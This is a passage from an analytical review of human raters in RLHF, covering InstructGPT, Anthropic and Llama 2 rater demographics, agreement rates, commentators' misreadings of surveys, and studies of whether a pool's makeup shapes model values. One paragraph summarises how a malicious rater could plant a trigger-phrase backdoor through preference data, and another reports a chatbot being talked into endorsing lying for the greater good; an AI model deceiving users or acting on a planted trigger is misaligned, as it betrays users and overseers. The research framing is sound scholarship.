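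Anthropic's sample also mixed two rating tasks. Bai and colleagues drew the 320 comparisons from a test set taken from their first two stages of data, in which about 31% of comparisons came from red-teaming. If the sample had the same mix, raters chose the more harmful of two answers in about 100 of the 320 comparisons. OpenAI's ranking task had no equivalent to this harmfulness judgment.

Agreement may also depend on how close the answers were in quality. OpenAI's interface encouraged raters to mark ties when two answers seemed equally good, and Ouyang and colleagues do not explain how ties affect their agreement rate. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest preference, which should have removed many near-ties and raised agreement. But many of its pairs came from models that already picked the best of several drafts. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted raters'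 choices less accurately when both answers had high scores, and one reason they suggest is that sophisticated answers are harder to tell apart.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied whether disagreement in RLHF data comes mainly from the individual items, the choice of annotators or the form of the task. They annotated the same dataset several times under different conditions. In one format, annotators rated each answer alone, and in another they chose between two. Only a design of this kind can separate the three causes. The items, annotators and task all differed between OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's. Meta's statistic for its evaluation raters is not comparable with either figure because it corrects for chance and gives credit for near-agreement.

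### Representative of whom?

Critics often call rater pools unrepresentative, and Ouyang and colleagues say the same of their own pool. Whether a pool is representative depends on the population it is supposed to represent, which could be, for example, adults in the United States, the people who use the model, or everyone the model affects.

Three of the 18 people who gave OpenAI a nationality were American, or 17%. That is far too few for a sample of US adults and too many for a sample of the world, since the United States has about 4% of the world's population. If everyone in Anthropic's pool lived in the United States, the pool meets the first condition for representing US adults, but it over-represents US residents by a factor of more than twenty compared with the world population.

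Ganguli and colleagues compared their red team with the US population, a natural choice because they recruited the workers there. The select workers match that population fairly closely on ethnicity but poorly on education. But none of the three companies was building a model only for Americans, and Ganguli and colleagues list "Who should red team and why?" among the questions they want the research community to settle.

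Matching the raters to the users sounds more sensible for a commercial product. OpenAI published no demographics for its customers, so nobody outside the company can check whether InstructGPT's raters matched them. The early customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees, and most of them wrote in English. A pool of raters in which nearly 90% have degrees might be similar to those customers but very different from the general public. Anthropic had no public users to match in April 2022, because it had not yet released an assistant. Meta let anybody download Llama 2, so it could not have known who the users would be.

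Models also affect people who don't use them. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, the employer is the user, but the result affects the applicants. That is an argument for the widest standard, which would count everyone affected.

Forty raters drawn in proportion to the world's population would include about seven Chinese people, seven Indians and one or two Americans. Many of them would not read English well enough to work on a project like InstructGPT. A developer could hire only fluent English speakers from each country, but they would tend to be richer and better educated than most people there. To get a more representative pool, the developer would have to collect data in many languages, which is a much larger change than hiring different people.

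Proportional representation also does little for small groups. About two-thirds of random pools of 40 people would include nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. That may be acceptable for rating general helpfulness, but to recognise insults aimed at the group, a developer would do better to recruit several of its members deliberately, even though the pool would then not match any population.

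## 2022 to 2025: what outside commentators concluded

Writers outside the three companies had little information about the raters: OpenAI's survey of 19 InstructGPT raters, Anthropic's survey of 143 raters, and nothing on the people Meta used. Five works from December 2022 to September 2025 use these surveys to discuss whose judgments a chat model reflects. Four of the five give demographic figures, and each of those four misstates or misinterprets at least one.

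### Raters as one layer of the model

Magee, Arora and Munn (2022), in *Structured Like a Language Model*, examined InstructGPT with ideas from psychoanalysis. They accepted that the program has no body or life history, but used the deliberate fiction that it is a "subject" to ask where its apparent scruples come from. They traced these scruples to several groups of people. People on the internet wrote the text that GPT-3 learned from, customers supplied prompts, OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions, and raters ranked answers. Programmers and users then steered the finished model with their own settings and prompts. In the paper's analogy with Freud, the internet text is the unconscious, and the raters' work, done under OpenAI's instructions, is the superego that holds it in check.

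Magee and colleagues use no demographic figures. Their account of the raters relies on the team of 40 and OpenAI's screening test. They call the screening a strange echo of the way raters went on to assess the model, and the InstructGPT paper supports this comparison. They are less accurate in calling Upwork a "microtasking" platform. The term suggests people who work briefly for a few cents a job, whereas the InstructGPT paper describes contractors who did the task full-time.

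Magee and colleagues also interviewed three chatbots they had built on InstructGPT. They told one to be helpful, one to be truthful and one to avoid harm, then tried to talk each out of its principle. The truthful bot first said that no scenario could justify deception, but after a series of leading questions it agreed that a chatbot might lie for the greater good.

The interviews are good evidence that a few messages from a user can override what a model learned in training. They are much weaker evidence of the raters' influence, because every bot had all the layers at once. To isolate that influence, Magee and colleagues would have had to put the same questions to GPT-3, which was trained on internet text but not on raters' judgments.

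### From 44% of respondents to half the workforce

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed what can go wrong with RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a problem fundamental if solving it would require a different method, and tractable if developers could fix it by using RLHF better. They class the difficulty of finding representative raters as tractable, so their complaint is about how companies hire raters rather than about learning from human judgments.

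They write that OpenAI "reported working with roughly 50% Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals". The published figures are 22% for each, or 44% together, which probably means 8 of the 18 people who gave a nationality. Rounding 44% up to 50% is generous, but the larger change is that they apply the figure to everyone who did the work, when it describes only those who answered a survey. If the pool had 40 members, anywhere from 8 to 30 could have been Filipino or Bangladeshi. Their other OpenAI figure, that about half of the raters were aged 25 to 34, is close to the survey's 47.4%, which also describes only respondents.

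Casper and colleagues write that Anthropic hired a group that was 68% White from an initial population that was 82% White. Both percentages are correct, but the paper misdescribes how the groups were related. The 82% figure is for the general workers, all of whom came from MTurk. The 68% figure is for the select workers, about half of whom came from Upwork and so had never been in the first group.

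The mistake makes it look as if Anthropic's selection process produced a less White group, but recruiting on Upwork could explain the whole difference. If 14 of the 28 select workers who answered came from each marketplace, and the MTurk half had the same share of White people as the general workers, then 11 or 12 of the MTurk workers would have been White, leaving 7 or 8 among the 14 from Upwork.

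Casper and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, but say that the exact cause "remains unclear". They see a clear selection effect in OpenAI's choice of raters who agreed with its researchers, and the screening test supports this. They add that the instructions given to raters are another arbitrary choice, and that nobody had published research on how different instructions change the result. They also write that raters' demographics can cause biases that models amplify, but they offer no experiment on these raters.

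Casper and colleagues also raise the danger of malicious raters. Anthropic let raters talk to its models about anything, so a malicious rater could have taught a model to misbehave in response to a certain phrase by preferring harmful answers whenever it appeared. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how feasible this would be. According to Bai and colleagues, about 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. It would be easier for one of them to do this than for an occasional worker.

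### Figures from the wrong survey

The philosophers of science González Barman, Lohse and de Regt make the most developed case for varied raters in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024). (The 2026 statistical review with the same main title is a different work.) They argue that people's social positions affect what they notice. One of their examples is that primatologists overstated the role of males in social hierarchies until more women entered the field. The philosophers expect a model to become more reliable, as well as fairer, if its raters have different perspectives from one another.

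One weakness of the analogy is that scientists read one another's work, argue and change their minds, but raters in ordinary RLHF never see each other's judgments. If five liberal raters prefer answer A and five conservative raters prefer answer B, the reward model fits their judgments best by scoring both answers equally, which is different from learning to write a balanced answer. González Barman and colleagues recognise much of this. They propose letting raters discuss and revise their judgments, and building reward models that preserve disagreement. Their argument therefore supports changing the whole procedure more than simply hiring a more varied group of raters.

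The paper reprints OpenAI's demographic table of InstructGPT's raters in full and summarises it correctly. But the next part of the paper wrongly describes the same raters as "almost half American and a third Filipino". The table gives 17% American and 22% Filipino.

González Barman and colleagues probably confused the InstructGPT survey with OpenAI's 2020 survey of the raters for its summary project. The wrong figures closely match the 2020 survey, in which 45% of respondents were American and 30% Filipino. They later write that more than 85% of InstructGPT's raters had a university degree, which fits the 86% that Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 better than the 89% in the InstructGPT table.

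They also write that OpenAI shifted its priority from helpfulness to truthfulness and harmlessness in later phases of training. In fact, the change applied only to the final evaluations, as they correctly say elsewhere in the paper.

González Barman and colleagues are also more definite about the cause of political bias than Casper and colleagues, who had said in their survey that it was unclear. In a list of problems drawn from that survey, González Barman and colleagues write that politically unbalanced answers seem to be associated with the demographic makeup of the raters. Elsewhere they are more cautious, and suggest that developers try rater pools of different compositions to learn how far this "actually influences the response behaviour" of models.

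### Does feedback from users widen the pool?

González Barman and colleagues say that the early pool of raters lacked diversity but that this has improved significantly since OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. As of January 2024, users in 193 countries could give feedback. They could give an answer a thumbs up or down, choose between two answers, or say whether a regenerated answer was better than the first.

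That is a count of places where people can give feedback. González Barman and colleagues don't report who gives it or how much of it OpenAI uses in training, so the count doesn't show whether the pool has widened. They acknowledge that ChatGPT's users are probably younger and better educated than the public, and that people who give feedback may be unusual even among users.

Feedback can also come from many countries and still be concentrated in one. Suppose 60% of the feedback came from one country and the rest came equally from the other 192. Two randomly chosen pieces of feedback would then come from the same country 36% of the time. The 18 people who gave OpenAI a nationality for InstructGPT came from 10 countries, and two of them chosen at random would share a nationality only 10% of the time. The pool of 193 countries in this invented example is therefore less varied than the pool of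 10.

One clear advantage of user feedback over paid rating is that users know what they meant by a prompt. But they receive no training or instructions, and Casper and colleagues warn that data taken freely from users may be biased or even poisoned.

### An ethnicity becomes an address

Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that chatbots persuade people through how they work as well as what they write. For example, a model that always answers in a certain style of English presents that style as correct, and users have no way to learn whose preferences it reflects.

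Lodoen and Orchard describe OpenAI's raters as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi, "50% of all crowd workers". The word "all" obscures the fact that the data come from a survey that fewer than half of the raters answered. They cite a 2024 paper by Arzberger and colleagues for the figure rather than OpenAI's table.

The figure also fits poorly with their worry that RLHF reinforces a dominant form of English. If raters simply passed on their own English, a pool that was half Filipino and Bangladeshi should have pushed the model towards Philippine and Bangladeshi English. GPT-3's training data, the researchers' screening of raters and the written instructions are all more likely sources of a dominant style.

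Outside commentators have also changed the meaning of the agreement rates. They report that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with *each other* 76% of the time, and that Anthropic's researchers found a lower rate, 63%, *among* their raters.

OpenAI's screening cutoff of 75% and Anthropic's 63% are both rates of agreement between raters and researchers. The 76% figure matches none of the rates OpenAI published. Lodoen and Orchard discuss the 63% as an example of disagreement among raters, but it does not show how often raters disagreed with one another.

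In *Decoding Alignment*, a 2025 audit of developers' public documents, Ilias Chalkidis writes that InstructGPT's raters were "based" predominantly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%). But 53% is the share of respondents who gave their *ethnicity* as Southeast Asian, and 17% is the share who gave their *nationality* as American. Neither question asked where people lived, though the InstructGPT paper's own remark about residence makes the mistake easy to make.

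A reader who compared the four accounts would find several different workforces. The right-hand column applies each description to a pool of 40 people.

| Source | Description of InstructGPT's raters | Meaning for a pool of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey | 44% Filipino or Bangladeshi and 17% American, among those who answered | At least 8 Filipinos or Bangladeshis and at least 3 Americans |
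| Casper and colleagues | Roughly 50% Filipino or Bangladeshi | About 20 Filipinos or Bangladeshis |
| González Barman and colleagues | Almost half American, a third Filipino | About 18 Americans and 13 Filipinos |
| Lodoen and Orchard | 50% Filipino or Bangladeshi | 20 Filipinos or Bangladeshis |
| *Decoding Alignment* | 53% based in Southeast Asia, 17% in the United States | About 21 people living in Southeast Asia and 7 in the United States |

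Chalkidis makes a more consequential mistake when he says that OpenAI's customers judged answers. He writes that OpenAI collected preferences on about 10,000 prompts from its raters and on about 41,000 from its customers, and finds it unclear how customers could have done this without guidelines or training. But the table he cites lists who wrote the prompts, and OpenAI's raters ranked the answers to all of them. If he were right, customers would have judged the answers to 80% of the prompts, and it would hardly matter who the forty raters were.

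His figures for Anthropic are better, but they describe only the select workers. He says 68% of all the raters were White, which leaves out the general workers, who were 82% White and did most of the red-teaming. He says about 80% of the raters were 45 or younger, but 89% of the select workers were under 45. Adding the two largest age groups and leaving out the two people under 25 gives the lower figure. He calls the raters "solely US-based", which is very likely right, since Ganguli and colleagues describe their whole red team that way, including its Upwork members. He also says that Bai and colleagues do not explicitly state how many comparisons they collected, but they list the number for each stage.

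### The Kenyan workers in TIME's report

In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had labelled toxic text for OpenAI, including descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, for less than $2 an hour. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter that would detect such material. InstructGPT's contractors did a different job, but the two are easy to confuse because both helped make OpenAI's models less harmful.

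A label used for a filter marks a text as containing, for instance, hate speech. Magee and colleagues describe how filters and chat models fit together in OpenAI's products. One OpenAI team built InstructGPT, while another built a moderation model that scores text for sexual, hateful and violent content, self-harm and harassment. Such a filter can block an answer that raters would have liked, but it does not teach the language model which of two acceptable answers to give.

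None of the five works describes InstructGPT's raters as Kenyan. Casper and colleagues come closest to merging the raters with the Kenyan filter workers. They write that evaluating a model's outputs can be emotionally demanding, and cite the journalist Karen Hao, who reported on those workers in 2023.

None of the respondents to OpenAI's survey were Kenyan either, and the only African nationality reported was Zimbabwean. About 22 raters gave no nationality, so the survey cannot rule out that somebody in Kenya also worked on InstructGPT through Upwork or Scale AI. But TIME's findings about pay and distress concern the filter work and are not evidence about the people who ranked InstructGPT's answers.

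### From few raters to narrow values

Most of these commentators argue that the models learned a narrow set of values because a small number of similar people judged the answers. The number of raters was certainly small for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's select workers, but Meta probably had hundreds.

It is harder to tell whether the raters were similar. Casper and colleagues describe a largely Filipino and Bangladeshi pool, and González Barman and colleagues describe a largely American and Filipino one, but both treat the pool they describe as unrepresentative. Since they make the same criticism of pools with different nationalities, it cannot depend much on the nationality figures. The screening test is better evidence that the raters were similar.

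One reply is that the developers never claimed to have found the right people. Ouyang and colleagues say so explicitly, which fairly answers the charge that they presented forty contractors as representative of humanity. But it does not help a user whose values differ from the raters', because the model behaves the same way whatever its makers claimed.

Some later documents made claims that the 2022 disclaimer does not cover. Chalkidis found that Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 3.7, and Alibaba's for Qwen 2, describe aligning the model with "human values". Anthropic was referring to training based on a written list of principles, so the raters were no longer the only source of those values.

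Another reply is that raters rarely had to make a moral judgment. Among the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 1.1% asked for a moral judgment and 7.7% asked for an opinion. If those shares hold for all 33,207 prompts, about 365 asked for a moral judgment and 2,560 for an opinion, or about 9 and 64 per rater if 40 raters divided them equally. By contrast, 45.6% of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an outline.

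These percentages are rough because OpenAI changed the labels it applied to prompts during the project, so not every prompt has every label. Prompts asking for a moral judgment made up 0.3% of the validation set, and those asking for an opinion made up 11.2% of the test set. OpenAI also has no figure for how many training prompts asked for advice, which often involves values.

The reply does not apply to Anthropic's data, because 27% of its comparisons came from red-teaming, and each of those required a judgment about harm.

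Even for InstructGPT, counting moral questions misses most of the judgments that depend on values. A request for an email asking a manager for a day off would not be counted as a moral question, but a rater comparing two drafts has to decide how deferential an employee should be, and people used to different workplaces may disagree. Whatever the prompt, raters also marked on OpenAI's form whether each answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, whether it gave harmful advice and whether it expressed a moral judgment.

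Every comparison involves tone, hedging and willingness to refuse, and raters' preferences about these can carry over to subjects they seldom saw. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and to answer questions about code from data that contained very little of either. A preference for cautious answers, learned from thousands of everyday requests, could likewise affect how it answers a question about abortion. Magee and colleagues noticed that their helpful bot was tentative, agreeable and deferential on almost any subject. This is what one would expect if preferences carry over, but the evidence is weak because they had told the bot to be helpful and had no other model to compare it with.

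This objection supports the claim that InstructGPT's values were narrow, but not the claim that the raters' backgrounds made them narrow. OpenAI told raters to reward humility and put helpfulness first, and those instructions could have made the model hedge and comply in much the same way whatever the nationalities of its forty raters.

The scarcity of moral questions also makes the agreement statistics less reassuring. Suppose that two groups of raters chose the same answer 73% of the time on ordinary prompts and never did so on prompts asking for a moral judgment. Their overall agreement rate would be 72.2%, a drop smaller than OpenAI's 1.5-point margin of error, so even complete disagreement on moral questions would not have visibly changed the published rate. Researchers have to examine those questions separately to detect such disagreement, as several experiments on models' opinions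 have since done.

### Later documents say less about raters

*Decoding Alignment* gets some individual figures wrong, but it is the broadest check on what developers disclose. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each of six model families, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. Some of the other questions cover which objectives the developer chose, who chose them, and what happens when they conflict. The rest cover how the developer collected, filtered and used human judgments, how many it collected, and whether it published them.

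| Model family | Early documents on raters | Later documents on raters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Number, recruitment, screening and a survey, for InstructGPT | Nothing further for GPT-4 or its successors, including GPT-5 |
| Anthropic's Claude | Recruitment, selection and a survey, in the 2022 paper | A general statement about "data work platforms" for Claude 3 and Claude 4 |
| Meta's Llama | Entrance tests, for Llama 2 | Nothing further for Llama 3 or Llama 4 |
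| Google's Gemini | A statement that some data projects consider diversity | Nothing further |
| Google's Gemma | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing | Nothing |

Only two of the six families came with a demographic survey of raters, both from spring 2022. Chalkidis reads Meta's entrance tests as applying to the people who wrote example answers, and says it is unknown whether the people who made the 1.4 million comparisons also took them. If they did not, Meta's raters may have been freer to apply their own opinions than the tests suggest.

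Chalkidis attributes the decline to a change in the documents' purpose. Newer ones focus on test results and new abilities, and many are technical reports or system cards (a developer's own descriptions of a model) rather than research papers. The work has also changed. Meta wrote that most of Llama 3's training data was "model-generated", and Anthropic has used AI to generate feedback based on a written list of principles since before Claude 2.

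But Anthropic still used human raters. Its document for Claude 3 lists choosing between a model's outputs among the tasks that outside workers do, and its document for Claude 4, from May 2025, includes a similar statement. In July 2023, Casper and colleagues had proposed that companies using RLHF disclose more about it so that outsiders could audit them. Two years later, Chalkidis found that neither Claude document gave figures on how many outside workers there were or who they were.

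## 2023 to 2026: does the makeup of a pool show up in the model?

People who blame a model's behaviour on its raters usually point to a trait that the raters and the model share. For example, most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey had degrees, and later OpenAI models gave opinions resembling those of educated Americans. That resemblance doesn't by itself show that the raters passed their opinions on.

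The raters may have made the model's opinions resemble their own, but other causes could produce the same resemblance. The text used to train a model before raters are involved may already favour some opinions. The prompts determine which subjects the later training covers. Written instructions can lead raters with different views to choose the same answer. Researchers also decide which raters to keep, how to combine their judgments and how hard to train the model on those judgments.

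To separate these causes, a researcher would train two models from the same base and change only the pool of raters, with both pools judging the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. Two random samples from a single pool would also produce slightly different models, so the researcher would need to measure that difference. OpenAI's held-out tests never varied the makeup of the training pool. Outsiders can't run this experiment with the original data, because OpenAI and Meta kept their comparisons private and Anthropic released its comparisons without the raters' demographics.

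### Models compared with American survey groups

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They took the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The score for one question is

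1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of places along the scale of answers by which one would have to move the group's responses to match the model's. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

The table gives the average scores for a base model and a model tuned with human feedback from each company.

| Group of Americans | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
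|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's base model was about equally close to liberals and conservatives, and closer to poor people than to rich people. Its tuned model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, and closer to rich people than to poor people. But the tuned model was further from every group in the table, including liberals, than the base model was.

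This is because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Suppose a question has two answers and a group splits 60 to 40 between them. A model that gives each answer 50% scores 0.90, while a model that gives the majority's answer 99% scores only 0.61, because it almost entirely leaves out the minority's. This fits how RLHF works, since a pool that splits 60 to 40 can produce a model that almost always gives the majority's answer.

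Newer models do something similar. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas and told them to choose one option. On dilemmas that divided people evenly, a model's repeated answers agreed more than 91% of the time on average. Ten models from different families still agreed with one another more than 83% of the time. If each company's raters were the main influence on such advice, one might expect models from different companies to disagree more, although nobody outside the companies knows how much their current raters differ.

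Santurkar and colleagues also found that OpenAI's tuned models best matched people who were liberal, well-off, well educated, and either not religious or of a religion other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism. They wrote that these groups "line up with the demographics of the crowdworkers" in OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's raters.

That survey covered only one of these traits, education. Four of the 18 people who gave a nationality were from Bangladesh, where about nine in ten people are Muslim, so the religious pattern is little evidence that raters passed on their own views. Fifteen of the 18 were not American, so it is unclear which group of Americans they would have resembled.

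Both the tuned models and the base models represented Americans aged 65 and over poorly. None of OpenAI's respondents was over 64, but that can't explain the base models' result, because they had not been trained on raters' judgments.

Santurkar and colleagues did not claim to have recovered the makeup of OpenAI's pool, because the raters and data behind its commercial models were not public. They also had to classify the models from incomplete public descriptions, so a tuned model may not have started from the base model beside it in the table.

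The paper describes AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models. This is true for income, but on politics the tuned model moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. The gap between its liberal and conservative scores shifted towards liberals by 0.022, compared with 0.037 for OpenAI's. The two companies' tuning may therefore have pushed their models the same way, perhaps because both wanted polite and cautious answers, but two pairs of models are very little evidence.

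### The case of "delve"

Chatbots became known for overusing words such as "delve". A popular explanation is that companies hired raters in Nigeria and other African countries, where the word is more common in formal English.

The InstructGPT survey gives this explanation little support, since it lists no Nigerians and only one Zimbabwean. It doesn't refute the explanation either, because more than half of the raters gave no nationality and OpenAI may have hired different people for ChatGPT.

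Even if every rater were Nigerian, that would not establish why "delve" became more common. Researchers would first need to show that the increase happened during training on human judgments, rather than in the base model or from imitating written examples. Then they could show raters from several countries two answers that differ only in whether they contain "delve". For the explanation to hold, Nigerian raters would have to prefer the version with the word more often than other raters do.

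### The same labels can produce different values

Reward models are a better place than chatbots to look for raters' influence, because reward models learn directly from raters' comparisons. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven publicly available reward models, mostly in 2024, on 493 of the Pew questions. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities.

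These reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well. That is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models, and much closer to their result for base models. So training on human preferences does not always move a model towards the views of educated, well-off people.

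The seven reward models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. They were trained on several datasets, and at least one model, Starling, was trained on an AI's rankings instead of people's. A shared cause, such as similar pretraining text, would explain the similar order better than seven similar pools of raters would. But the correlation was only 0.42 for education, the trait that stands out in the result.

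The method may also favour some groups. A reward model that gave every answer nearly the same score would produce nearly equal probabilities, so it would look most like whichever group was most divided. If less educated respondents were more divided, they would match such a model well even if it had learned nothing about their opinions.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the influence of pretraining more directly by reversing the experiment described above. They kept the comparisons fixed and changed the starting model. They first had ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score possible one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

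Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". When one developer trained one of each on the same people's judgments, "Freedom" scored highest in the Llama version and "Love" in the Gemma version.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data. The gap in values between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. A clear difference remained with about 13,000 comparisons, and Llama and Gemma came close together only with roughly 100,000. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Christian and colleagues found the same difference between Llama and Gemma in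 versions that had only been pretrained, so earlier tuning by Meta and Google cannot fully explain it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had more comparisons than it took to close the gap between Llama and Gemma. Their raters still may not have erased the influence of pretraining, because Christian and colleagues tested only two kinds of values and trained only small models. When they compared Meta's and Google's instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, the gap generally grew with model size. Another team's pair of reward models also still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve more of the starting model.

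### Do different groups judge differently?

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. Its four tasks were rating how offensive Reddit comments were, rating how polite emails were, rewriting emails to sound more polite, and answering questions about a passage.

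For the first task, 262 people rated 1,500 comments on a scale from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Pei and Jurgens chose many borderline comments because they expected raters' backgrounds to matter most there. They then estimated how much each group's ratings differed on average from a reference group's, after allowing for which comment was being rated.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in offensiveness rating |
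|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.18 |
| White | Asian | −0.10 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.41 |
| Aged 60 to 64 | Aged 18 to 25 | +0.31 |
| Women | Men | −0.02 (not significant) |
| College degree | High school | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.05 (not significant) |

Black raters scored the same comment 0.29 points higher for offensiveness than White raters did on average, which is about 7% of the scale's range. Education made no clear difference to these ratings. In reading comprehension, however, people with graduate degrees scored 6 points higher out of 100 than people who had finished only high school. A highly educated pool like OpenAI's may therefore have been better at noticing when an answer misread a text, but no more likely to find an answer offensive.

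Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with older scores for the same comments. White raters' averages correlated with the old scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian raters' averages at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suggest that most of the original raters were probably White. But each comment had fewer than nine ratings, and in a sample that matches the US population, only about one of them would come from a Black rater. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so White raters' averages would have correlated better with the old scores even if every group had the same opinions.

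Taubenfeld and colleagues found much smaller differences. They showed 2,262 dilemmas to a pool of 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, and ten people judged each dilemma. In one, a manager who is afraid of layoffs must choose whether to admit it to the team or hide it. The researchers calculated how often people in each group chose the action that showed a particular trait, such as empathy.

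Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. American and English raters both chose it 42% of the time. The largest difference by age was also on empathy. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across groups.

One reason the two studies differ is that they looked at different groups. The clearest differences in POPQUORN were by race and age, but Taubenfeld and colleagues published no breakdown by race or education. Neither study found much difference between men and women.

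The averages could also hide disagreement. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another choose the empathetic action in one dilemma, and the figures are reversed in the next. Both groups average 50% but disagree strongly about each dilemma, so a developer training on those dilemmas would get very different comparisons from the two groups.

The form of the question matters even more for RLHF. Raters in POPQUORN scored each comment by itself, so someone who is more easily offended could give every comment a higher score. Taubenfeld and colleagues' raters chose between two actions, as raters do when they compare two answers. If Black raters score every comment 0.29 points higher than White raters, both groups will still agree on which of two comments is worse. Such a uniform difference would not affect a reward model trained on comparisons. It could have affected Google's LaMDA, whose raters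 labelled each answer separately.

POPQUORN is good evidence that groups use a scale of offensiveness differently, but weaker evidence that they would prefer different answers when comparing two. To show that, researchers would have to find pairs of answers that the groups rank in opposite orders.

### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest to training a model twice and changing only the pool of raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, scoring each one for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. A model without safety training had written the answers, so many of them were crude or hostile.

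Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black raters rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White raters did. Given the study's statistical model, these percentages probably refer to odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating an answer above a certain level of toxicity, 18% lower odds would give a man a 45% chance.

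They then trained seven kinds of model, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. Each group in a pair supplied the same number of ratings. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

| Ratings used for training | Compared with | Quality measured | Average difference |
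|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals' | Conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' | Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's | Men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Ali and colleagues describe them as differences of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

The differences between groups vary in size relative to the effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. But training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that quality by only 0.083, and the difference between liberals and conservatives was 0.049, more than half that gain.

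How Ali and colleagues handled multiple ratings of the same answer affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, but by only 0.158 when they replaced each answer's ratings with the majority vote. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between women and men.

The experiment supports, with some reservations, the claim that a pool's makeup can affect a model. Each rater saw five answers drawn at random, so the groups did not judge identical sets. Only 138 participants were Black, so their group supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. With so few ratings, which answers each group happened to see could affect the results.

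It is also unclear what the models learned. Conservative and Black raters had given the answers higher marks for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. These raters may have wanted something different from a chatbot, or they may have been more generous, so that their ratings did less to steer the model away from cold answers. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness, which may be closer to how liberal or White raters do. Its ratings matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but the experts may also rate more like those groups.

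### Does a more representative pool produce a different model?

Most proposals for improving rater pools would mix groups in better proportions rather than train on one group at a time. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested this approach in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, using PRISM, a public dataset of conversations in which people from many countries scored models' answers and gave their demographic details.

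The full dataset supplied 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. Sana and colleagues used a lottery to pick a panel of 145 whose ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age roughly matched those of American adults. They trained one version of Llama on all the comparisons and another on only the panel's. They judged the models against 75 rules for AI behaviour that an earlier project had drawn up with about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers.

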